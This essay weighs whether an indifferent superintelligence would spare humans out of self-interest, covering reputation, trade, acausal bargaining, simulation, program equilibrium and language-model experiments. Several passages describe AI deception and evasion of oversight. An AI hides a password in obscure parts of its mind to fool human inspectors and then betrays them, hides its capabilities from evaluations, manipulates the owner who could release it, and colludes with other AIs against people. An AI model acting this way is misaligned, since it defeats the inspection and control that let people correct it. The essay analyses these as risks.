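# Would a Superintelligence Treat Humans Well Out of Self-Interest? Testing the Arguments from Reputation, Trade, Acausal Bargaining and Simulation

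## What are the optimistic arguments, and how can they be tested?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of whether rival states might agree not to build one, defines it slightly more narrowly as a system that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all economically relevant domains". Many writers on AI risk argue that unless its builders managed to give it the right goals, such a system would take what it wanted from people and leave them dead or powerless. Some writers, including economists, accept that the goals may be wrong but are still fairly hopeful. They think a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would still treat them decently because that would serve its own ends.

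The dispute is therefore about an indifferent AI, meaning one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, positive or negative. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual reasons for taking this case seriously. He argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or maximizing the number of paperclips in existence. He also argued that very different goals call for the same means, including staying in operation and acquiring resources. The "paperclip maximizer" is now the stock example. It is not hostile to people, but they occupy land, use energy and metal, and might try to switch it off. This gives it some reason to get rid of them, though other considerations might outweigh that reason.

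### Caring and strategic reasons

An AI that cares about people values their welfare for its own sake. An indifferent AI can have at most a strategic reason to treat them well, meaning that doing so helps it achieve some other goal. The two may behave identically for a long time, until circumstances change and treating people well no longer serves the indifferent AI's goal. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi and which cooperates with people because cooperation yields more decimals. Once it expected more decimals from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

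Sparing people might take very little of an AI's resources, but this doesn't help the optimistic case much either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault has $170 billion and will not send a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as the fraction of the Sun's energy that an AI enclosing the Sun would lose by letting Earth have its light. He can easily afford $77, but he needs a reason to spend it. An indifferent AI does not want humans to flourish, so an argument from self-interest has to name a benefit to the AI that outweighs the resources it would give up, however few they are.

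### Four proposed benefits

The most familiar optimistic argument is about reputation. An AI that spreads out from Earth might one day meet other civilizations or their AIs, and it cannot know beforehand how they will judge it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that an AI which had wiped out its makers would look like a ruthless maximizer, and that others might attack it or shut it out of alliances. Living, thriving humans would be evidence of restraint. On this view, an AI could use a small share of its resources to keep humans alive and well, and so reduce its risk of a large loss.

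Economists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to make. Murphy (2015), in *I Will Fear No Evil*, argues that the best way to keep a machine friendly is to make sure it "has read David Ricardo", the nineteenth-century economist associated with the principle. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the argument more carefully. A superintelligence might produce zinc better than people can, but any computing power it used for zinc would be unavailable for designing nanomachines or starships, so it does better to leave the zinc to humans and keep them productive. In much of Thompson's model, however, it then taxes them instead of paying them. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, responds to the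 objection that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, and humans cannot force them to do it. Grace thinks people fail to trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, whereas an AI could communicate with people.

An acausal bargain is an exchange between parties who never interact, each acting on its prediction of the other. Its proponents start from the possibility that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many agents who reason in similar ways but want different things. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), an agent who takes the others' goals into account gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same, and everyone may end up better off. The hope for human survival is roughly that an AI that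 wants paperclips would spare the humans in its power, while beings who value human life would make some paperclips somewhere the AI will never see.

The last proposal relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines a future civilization that has built a safe superintelligence and simulates many societies on the verge of building AI. If a simulated AI seizes power but leaves the humans free on their planet, the civilization gives it ten planets in base reality, the physical world outside any simulation. An AI that cannot tell whether its world is simulated would give up one planet by sparing the humans if its world is real, and gain ten if it is simulated. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later used the term "anthropic capture"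 for an AI restraining itself because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward or punish it. Matolcsi considers the scheme basically an acausal trade described differently, though he finds the simulation version easier to think about.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Writers on both sides use the same small model of cooperation and betrayal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give these prison terms in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

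| | B stays silent | B betrays A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A serves 2 years, B serves 2 | A serves 4 years, B serves 1 |
| A betrays B | A serves 1 year, B serves 4 | A serves 3 years, B serves 3 |

A serves one year less by betraying, whatever B does: one year instead of two if B stays silent, and three instead of four if B betrays. The same holds for B. Two prisoners who reason this way serve three years each, when they could have served two by both staying silent. The prisoners need not be selfish. Any two agents who rank the outcomes this way will both end up worse off, even if the numbers stand for paperclips or lives saved.

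Repetition can make silence the better choice, because each prisoner can punish the other later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* of another one, and that each prisoner responds to a betrayal by betraying in every later round. If both always stay silent, A expects to serve 2/(1 − *d*) years. If A betrays at once, A serves 1 year now and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 1 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Silence leads to less prison time whenever *d* is above one half. At *d* = 0.9, A expects 20 years from silence and 28 from betrayal; at *d* = 0.25, A expects about 2.7 from silence and 2 from betrayal. Thompson derives a condition of the same form for an AI that can either seize everything people have now or take a smaller share every year. The AI takes the smaller share if the future output it would otherwise destroy, discounted for delay, is worth at least as much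 as the extra it could seize today.

All of this depends on a later round. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for betrayal in it, and that round becomes a single game again. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the European powers that broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist. They expect a superintelligence to reach the same position towards humanity. An optimist has to reply either that the game goes on, perhaps against another player, or that cooperation can make sense even in a single game.

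### Two theories of rational choice

Whether acausal bargaining can make sense depends partly on what a rational agent should take into account. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act causes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider a prisoner's dilemma between perfect psychological twins. A prisoner who follows causal decision theory betrays her twin because her choice cannot affect what her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way and betrays her too.

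Logical decision theory is a family of views, functional decision theory among them, on which an agent should also weigh how others' accurate predictions depend on its way of deciding. The twin runs the same reasoning, so whatever that reasoning recommends, both will do. Only two outcomes are open, two years each or three years each, and the logical reasoner stays silent. (Evidential decision theory, a third view, gives the same answer because silence would be good news about the twin.)

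The argument works even if B is only a fairly good predictor of A rather than an exact copy, provided B's choice really does depend on what A is going to choose. Suppose B predicts A's choice correctly with probability *p* and does whatever B expects A to do. A's expected sentence is then 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) years for staying silent and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) years for betraying B. Silence gives the shorter expected sentence when *p* exceeds three quarters.

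That proviso is the most important part of the theory. Logical decision theory does not favor cooperation for its own sake. If the same reasoner faces a prisoner who will stay silent whatever she does, she betrays him and serves one year, since her own silence would gain her nothing. Programs that can read each other's code can use proofs to meet the proviso, but humans facing a superintelligence would have to try to meet it with much weaker methods.

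### Four questions

The optimistic arguments differ in what they require of people, and it is easy to lose track of this. Four questions bring it out:

1. Who must predict whom?
2. Who must verify what?
3. Who must be responsive?
4. What happens if that party cannot?

Predicting another agent means forming a correct expectation of what it will do later. Verifying means establishing, in a way a deceiver could not fake, that an agent will act or has acted as it says. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt honoring its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it had adopted that goal, just to get deals it would otherwise miss. A party is responsive if what it does depends on whether the other party will keep or break the bargain.

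A homeowner is deciding whether to pay a builder $10,000 in advance for a roof that is worth $15,000 to her and would cost him $7,000 to build. He would make $3,000 by building it and $10,000 by disappearing with the money, assuming for now that there are no courts, no other customers and no guilt. The homeowner must predict what he would do once he had the money, so she must verify something about him that a cheat could not fake. A friendly manner or a handsome brochure would not be enough. She must also be responsive, paying him if he would build and refusing if he would not.

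Good odds can justify paying a builder, but they don't give him a reason to build. Suppose eight local builders in ten finish their jobs. Paying one at random is worth 0.8 × $15,000 − $10,000, or $2,000, to the homeowner, so she may sensibly take the gamble. But if she pays because of that average, the builder gets his $10,000 whether or not he means to build. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page of the same online supplement, makes this point about promises from a young AI: if people treat betrayers and dealkeepers alike, the AI gains nothing by being a dealkeeper. So if the homeowner cannot tell which builders are honest, she either turns away an honest one, and both lose, or pays and relies on his caring about her.

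If the neighbors can inspect the finished roof before deciding whether to hire him, the builder has a strategic reason to build, since three more jobs at $3,000 profit each outweigh the $7,000 he would save by vanishing. He must predict that they will look, but the homeowner can be a hopeless judge of character, because the neighbors are now the ones who verify his work and respond to it. Inspecting a roof is also much easier than judging a builder's intentions.

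The same shift happens among the four arguments. A common objection to all of them is that people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to know what it will do. The objection is serious when humanity is in the homeowner's position. It has less force against the reputation argument, where the watchers are aliens or other AIs, and against the simulation argument, where they are the simulators. In a simple swap of goods, nobody may need to predict much. An acausal bargain requires each party to predict the other without ever being able to check.

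An AI could also treat humans badly even if competent watchers exist somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a used-car dealer who sells sound cars to mechanics and broken ones to customers who cannot tell the difference. They suspect an AI would likewise keep faith with those able to detect a breach and cheat the rest. The builder's neighbors protect the homeowner only because the roof they inspect is hers. The questions apply equally to the pessimists, since anyone sure that a superintelligence would betray humanity is also predicting its choices.

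### What "wishful" means

Critics often dismiss these arguments as wishful. We can call an argument wishful when someone starts from the outcome they hope for and leaves the hard step unstated. For example, someone might argue that a builder will finish the roof because honest dealing makes everyone richer. Honest dealing may well make everyone richer, but they haven't explained how this builder would lose by leaving with the money.

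A hopeful motive alone does not make an argument bad. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) wrote an open letter giving future AIs around forty reasons to spare humanity, including simulations, an acausal deal and the usefulness of people as workers. One reader objected that an AI should discount the whole letter, because anybody whose life depends on a conclusion will argue for it whether or not it is true. Turchin replied that arguments should be analysed before they are discounted, and that badly wanting a result may help a person find strong ones. The objection holds where the AI would have to take Turchin's word for something, such as whether people will carry out their side of a deal. If the AI can check the reasoning itself, Turchin's motive is irrelevant. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* is plainly hopeful, but it acknowledges that its argument could fail because distant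 observers may be unable to verify that humans are thriving, in which case an AI could kill humans and fake the evidence.

People also tend to switch to a new argument when the current one runs into difficulty, but a second argument with a missing step does not fill the gap in the first. Yudkowsky complains that when he explains why the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to leave Earth its sunlight, people answer that the AI will love humans like parents. He says that if he had started with parental love, they would have answered that the solar system is large.

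## When does keeping a bargain depend on being readable?

A bargain with an AI that will soon be too strong to punish is a prisoner's dilemma with no later round. Such an AI might still have a reason to keep its word, which is usually explained with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out two boxes, an open one holding $1,000 and a closed one. A player can take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. It has made its prediction and left by the time she chooses.

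A player who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes. Her choice can't change the contents, and whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking it alone. A player who follows logical decision theory takes only the closed box, since its contents depended on how the predictor expected her to reason. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the closed box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and the two boxes together are worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box pays better once *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Soares gives this threshold in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argues against the hope that a superintelligence would spare people for game-theoretic reasons.

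Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. It grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. A superintelligence that reasoned causally would have no reason to honor a bargain once it had received what it was promised, unless it had bound itself beforehand. Assuming logical decision theory therefore helps the optimists' case, and it is worth granting them that assumption.

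### When the other side has already decided

Soares then changes one detail of the puzzle. One box now contains $1 million and the other $1,000 whatever the player is going to do, and the player knows this. The logical reasoner now takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. In the original puzzle she left the $1,000 behind because that was how to get the million.

He makes the same point with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. The logical reasoner betrays it, just as she betrays a prisoner who will stay silent whatever she does.

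There is an exception when enough other players punish anyone who would betray a rock. Soares imagines a world in which 10% of opponents are rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Using the prison terms from earlier, a player who betrays rocks serves one year against each rock and three years against everyone else, or 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 years on average. A player who cooperates with everyone, including rocks, serves two years every time. With these prison terms, betraying rocks would shorten the average sentence only if rocks made up more than half of all opponents. Soares doubts that the real universe holds many powerful agents who punish the exploitation of rocks, but this is a guess about unknown agents, and decision theory cannot settle it.

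People who would release a superintelligence no matter what they found inside it are in the same position as the rock. To do better, they would have to make their decision depend on what the AI would later do.

### How much dependence is enough?

A simple algebraic example illustrates how much. Suppose people inspect an AI and then decide whether to release it. (Whether they could hold it until they had decided is a separate problem.) In exchange for release, the AI is supposed to hand over a share *s* of everything it later controls. People release a cooperator, an AI that would hand over the share, with probability *a*, and a betrayer, an AI that would keep everything, with probability *b*. For the AI, controlling everything it could after release has value 1, and staying locked up has value 0.

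A payer can then expect *a*(1 − *s*), and a betrayer can expect *b*. Paying is worthwhile only if

*a*(1 − *s*) ≥ *b*, or equivalently (*a* − *b*)/*a* ≥ *s*.

The left side of the second inequality is the proportion by which being a betrayer lowers the AI's chance of release. It is also the largest share the AI has any strategic reason to give.

| Chance of releasing a payer, *a* | Chance of releasing a betrayer, *b* | Largest share worth paying |
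|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | everything |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | two thirds |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | one half |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | one tenth |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | nothing |

If people ask for half of everything, betrayal has to cut the AI's chance of release at least in half. If they ask for one billionth, almost any difference is enough. When *a* is 0.9, *b* need only be nine ten-billionths lower. But if *a* equals *b*, the AI has no reason to give up even the billionth. In Newcomb's problem, the player gives up only $1,000 for a chance at $1 million, so the two probabilities need to differ by just one thousandth, which is why the predictor can be so poor.

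The condition is stricter if staying locked up has some value to the AI. If it were worth a fifth as much as controlling everything, an AI offered a half share would keep the bargain only if planning to betray it cut the AI's chance of release by at least 62.5%.

For a particular AI, *a* and *b* can be equal even if people are good at telling good AIs from bad ones. Suppose inspectors approve 90% of the AIs that care about people and only 10% of the indifferent ones. When they approve an indifferent AI, it is because they missed something, and they would have missed it whether or not that AI was going to keep the bargain. For that AI, *a* and *b* are both 0.1, so it keeps everything. Soares therefore asks whether the decision to release one particular AI depends on what that same AI would do with its freedom.

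A commenter under Soares's essay accepts this argument for large shares but thinks it fails against requests for between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. The condition gives this objection some force, since it is hard to believe that human inspection would be perfectly useless. Soares anticipated the objection. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, and he thinks a superintelligence could become confident that the chance its inspectors had been looking in the right place was about that small. He compares the evidence required to about 75 coin tosses, and the AI could get it by studying human brains and the record of the inspection. That is plausible if the inspectors missed the relevant part of its mind entirely, but less so if they came close to understanding it, because the AI would then find it harder to conclude that its choice had made no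 difference.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have worked out cases in which players can read each other perfectly, so one who keeps the bargain is certain of the reward and one who betrays is certain to lose it. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player of a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it moves. Tennenholtz considers a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects (betrays) otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection and serves at least three years instead of two, so neither gains by switching, even though the game has only one round. Tennenholtz also proves that, in any game, programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that leaves no player worse off than the others could force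 them to be.

The weakness is that the match must be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a copy of itself with an altered comment. A natural improvement is to simulate the other program and see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. Eventually one of the nested simulations stops at "cooperate", and the answer passes back up the chain.

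*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

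What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The authors show that they cooperate, using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P. If arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic can prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument runs as follows:

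1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
5. Each FairBot, given enough time to search, finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate.

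The fourth step is valid, though it can look circular. It relies on the conditional "if P is provable, then P is true", where P is the statement that the FairBots cooperate. The conditional holds for this P because the FairBots' code makes them cooperate when they find a proof that they will. Arithmetic can't prove the conditional for every P, since by Löb's theorem it would then prove every statement, including the false ones.

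The proof of Löb's theorem is also short. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the starting assumption, P is then true. This shows that if L is provable, P is true, which is equivalent to L. The argument has therefore proved L, and since L is provable, P follows.

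FairBot also has to look for the right kind of proof, because a program that cooperates by default loses to one that demands proof of cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, along with its mirror image, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the mirror image defect against each other, by the same kind of self-fulfilling proof. When the two different programs meet, the mirror image cooperates and the FairBot-like program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. The FairBot-like program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

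### A program that exploits the rock

FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, including CooperateBot, which, like the rock, cooperates no matter what its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They facetiously compare the situation to that of a person with a cold who would rather stay home than infect anyone. The virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, so in a sense it has cooperated. But nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it, because its "choice" didn't depend on what the patient would do.

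Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots.

The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can find no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that FairBot will find no such proof, PrudentBot needs arithmetic to be consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore assumes that arithmetic is consistent when it runs this test. Without this assumption, it could not cooperate even with copies of itself.

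PrudentBot counts against the simplest optimistic argument. It is very good at finding cooperation, even with programs that look nothing like it, but the same skill lets it exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. A superintelligence of this kind could deal honestly with another superintelligence and still take whatever it liked from people who couldn't read it. The PrudentBot paper describes the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial and says that its theorems have no direct implications for human beings, whose ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to such an exchange.

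### Reading with limited time and partial information

Some of this idealization can be dropped. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extended the FairBot result to programs that can search only proofs of limited length, and Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) studied players whose payoffs shrink as their programs spend more time computing. Such limits cause more trouble for PrudentBot's second test, which requires proving that some other program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be longer than the search itself, so a reader with the same search limit may not be able to find it. Whether the proof fits within the limit in the cases that matter depends on an open problem about proof length.

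Their treatment of partial information is closer to the human predicament. Suppose each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other player sees. They prove that being able to read then adds nothing, because the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. This is the case *a* = *b* again. Even plentiful information is useless if none of it bears on whether a player will keep the bargain. They give the example of testing an AI on sample problems, which leaves it free to behave differently on any input it can tell apart from a test.

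They also ran simulations with eight small programs, each of which received a blurred signal about its opponent's identity. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability, say 80%, to opponents it would be willing to cooperate with. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. With the 80% requirement and signals based on how the programs behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold fell to 0.14 with a 50% requirement and rose to complete transparency when programs required certainty.

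The exact thresholds mean little outside this setting, because both players knew the full list of eight programs, and nobody has such a list for the minds a superintelligence might have. More generally, a cautious reader is harder to cheat but needs to see more before it can make any deal. Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation because they are thinking of AIs that are supposed to monitor one another. AIs that can read each other may be able to make bargains that leave people out.

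### Experiments with language models

Language models can now read code that is far too messy for formal proof. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could see each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to predict.

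Such accuracy would be more than enough for a bargain. If a reader with 88% accuracy erred equally often in both directions, it would release 88% of the AIs that would keep the bargain and 12% of those that would break it. An AI would then have reason to hand over up to 86% of everything. But people wrote these strategies to win games, not to fool a reader, and each program determined how its player moved.

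Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested deception. They had agents built on one language model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games after seeing each other's previous code. They told some agents to mislead their opponents when this would help, including through how their code looked. Only these agents often used feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, but the deceivers and their targets were the same model and so presumably about equally clever, while people trying to read a superintelligence's mind would be less clever than it.

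Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum of money with them or takes it all. Every player takes both roles, and a language model reads the two strategies and works out what the dictator's requires. Glass compared nine strategies. Mirror, which shares with exactly those who would share with it, won. The strategies of always sharing and always taking did poorly. For each, another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. When he had two other models judge the same pairings, their decisions matched the first model's more than 96% of the time.

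Misreading in this game mostly hurt the player who was misread. Under the game's payoffs, receiving one share made up for giving about five, so a cooperative strategy that looked uncooperative lost a lot. Players therefore have a good reason to make themselves easy to read. But each player in this game is the document that others read, so it cannot publish one strategy and act on another. An AI, by contrast, could write an admirable statement of its strategy and not follow it.

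Glass's results also bear on whether anyone would defend the rock. One of his strategies, Chivalry, takes from players who would take from someone who always shares. Another, Cooperation coalition, takes from the unconditional sharers themselves because they help exploiters. He modeled how successful strategies spread under strong selection, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. About 80% of the populations ended with the unconditional sharers virtually extinct, and about 20% ended with Chivalry common and the sharers surviving. Chivalry needed a head start over its rival to win. These proportions depend on the nine strategies Glass chose, but they suggest that protection for the defenseless is possible, though not automatic.

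### How a weak reader gets singled out

The homeowner could reasonably hire a builder at random because most builders finished their jobs. Someone who cannot read an AI may face worse than average odds. In the used-car example from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. She should buy only if she is more than 80% confident that the car works. If she knows that 90% of used cars work, she can expect to gain $1,000 on average by buying one at random.

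But she may meet the dealer who saves his sound cars for mechanics and shows her a broken one. The 90% figure is still true of used cars in general, but it no longer describes the car in front of her. If even one seller in nine does this, her chance of getting a working car falls to 80% and her expected gain disappears. She has to learn to judge the particular car, or bring somebody who can, because knowing more about the average car would not help.

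Soares describes how an AI might do the same thing deliberately. It could make most of its mind clear to human inspectors but leave a few parts obscure. In one of those parts it could place a password, such as "potato", and a rule to cooperate only with those who understood its workings well enough to find the password. An alien superintelligence would read the AI's mind, find the password and say it, and the AI would deal honestly with it. Human inspectors would see a mind that looked mostly trustworthy, with the unclear parts that any complicated mind has, so they would release the AI and it would betray them.

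An AI that meant to keep its bargain would want people to be able to see its intention, but one that meant to break it would want to look equally readable. If people cannot tell real openness from a good imitation, they release both AIs with the same probability *a*, and the imitator gains *a* × *s* more on average, where *s* is the share it doesn't hand over.

Hiding things can also lose the AI trades, because some potential partners might understand a simple mind but not one with extra hidden machinery, and would refuse to deal with a mind they can't understand. Soares says he does not know how much obscurity would be best for the AI, but he argues that when half of the reachable universe is at stake, other traders are unlikely to offer enough to make up for losing it. This argument is much less convincing when the stake is tiny. If people ask for a billionth of the AI's resources, a password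 saves it at most a billionth. A one-in-a-million chance of scaring off a partner whose trade was worth a thousandth of those resources would be an equally large expected loss.

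## Could people strike a binding deal with an AI while they can still shut it down?

An AI that is not yet a superintelligence depends on people, who can still switch it off. They could let it grow in return for a share of whatever it later controls. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case in which both sides would badly want such a deal. A laboratory has built an indifferent AI, AI #1. A reckless competitor is two months from completing AI #2, a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy AI #1 too. If the laboratory releases AI #1 and AI #1 then shares what it gains, both AI #1 and humanity do far better than under AI #2.

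Yudkowsky and Soares think the deal fails even if AI #1 can bind itself, because when it says it has done so, people cannot tell whether it is being truthful, lying, or mistaken about itself. AI #1 could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have to know that the tools worked. If it isn't very intelligent yet, it may be wrong about how it will reason as a superintelligence, and if it is, it can probably build tools that mislead them. Safeguards have the same weakness, because an AI able to design robust ones can also leave itself a way around them.

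The threat from AI #2 also weakens people's bargaining position. If humanity gets nothing when AI #2 wins, releasing AI #1 is worth the risk however small the chance that it keeps its word, which puts people in the position of the rock. To give AI #1 a reason to keep its word, they would have to refuse to release it, and face AI #2, whenever they could not see that AI #1 would honor the deal.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which people halt an AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. Both sides then lose benefits that a credible promise would have preserved. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common, evaluations also fail to reveal which AIs are highly capable. Even a well-meaning AI has a reason to hide its abilities, so hiding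 them is not evidence of bad intentions.

### The owner of the box

Soares imagines a conversation with someone who has a paperclip maximizer in a box and can choose to release it. The owner can't fully understand its mind, but she guesses there is a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe if released. She reasons that this is worth a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than the next AI would leave. Soares objects that the owner would release a treacherous AI on the same reasoning, so the AI has no reason to keep its side of the deal. There may not even be an owner who decides, because Soares expects that in practice a bureaucracy will release the AI when competitors are close behind.

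An owner who could recognize an honest AI would still have to bargain over her share. If she would release any AI that was going to give her something, it has reason to give her almost nothing, so her decision must also depend on how large the share is.

Soares's most frequent objection is that the AI would manipulate its owner. Whenever the owner proposes a cleverer arrangement, he answers that the AI "hacks through you like butter". Letting the AI argue for its own honesty gives it more chances to persuade her, and if it can talk her into anything, she will release it whether or not it intends to keep its side of the deal. In that case, people had already lost the power to shut it down and had nothing left to bargain with. This is plausible for an AI close to superintelligence and much less so for a weaker one.

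A competing AI could also undercut the owner. She wants half the universe, but if another laboratory is close behind with a similar design, its AI might settle for a tenth. The two AIs could also trust the agreement if they could read each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences might even supervise the construction of a third that both trusted, and gradually transfer power to it until it could carry out their deal. AI #1's fear of AI #2 is therefore a reason to bargain with AI #2 as well as with people.

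Finally, the owner has to say what she wants. Soares supposes for simplicity that she wants only diamonds, which she describes as four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI replies that this leaves so much open that its best guess would probably be worthless to her. Human wishes in general are much harder to specify. People could give the AI examples labeled "good" and "bad", but they would label some things good that only looked good, and an AI that studied the labels would conclude that "good" meant whatever people would approve of. They could ask instead for what they would want on reflection, but they would have to check that the AI had attached the right concept to that phrase. Soares thinks the problem of specifying wishes can be solved in principle. It is a bigger problem for people who ask for a wonderful future than for people who ask the AI to leave Earth and its sunlight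 alone, although a clever AI might find loopholes in that request too.

### Would people who could check a promise still need one?

Soares concludes that anyone who could overcome all these obstacles would not need the bargain. They would have to verify, by examining the AI's mind, that it was going to benefit them because of an agreement. He thinks this is harder than verifying that an AI will benefit them unconditionally, so people who could do it could build a friendly AI instead. Elsewhere in the essay he is less certain, and says only that this is probably the case.

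Being able to recognize a friendly AI doesn't mean people can produce one. A test might approve 90% of the AIs that would do what people want and wrongly approve one in a thousand of the others. If only one in a million of the AIs people know how to train is friendly, testing them at random will approve about 1,100 unfriendly AIs for every friendly one. Such a test is nearly useless for finding a friendly AI, but it could still support a bargain. By the release condition, an indifferent AI that knows treachery would cut its chance of release from 90% to 0.1% has a reason to hand over almost any share people ask for, and so to become the kind of AI the test is meant to approve.

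Soares's alternative relies on the same motive. People would keep the paperclip maximizer suspended on a disk unless it wrote the code for a new AI. They would have to be able to see that the new AI would turn 0.1% of the universe into paperclips and use the rest as humanity would want on reflection. Soares presents this as avoiding logical bargaining, but the paperclip maximizer must still prefer writing honest code to writing code for an AI that would secretly make only paperclips. With the test above, honest code would bring it 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.09% of the universe on average, and dishonest code would bring it 0.1%, so it would narrowly prefer to cheat. If people offered 1%, honesty would bring it nine times as much as cheating, so a more generous offer can make up for some errors in the test.

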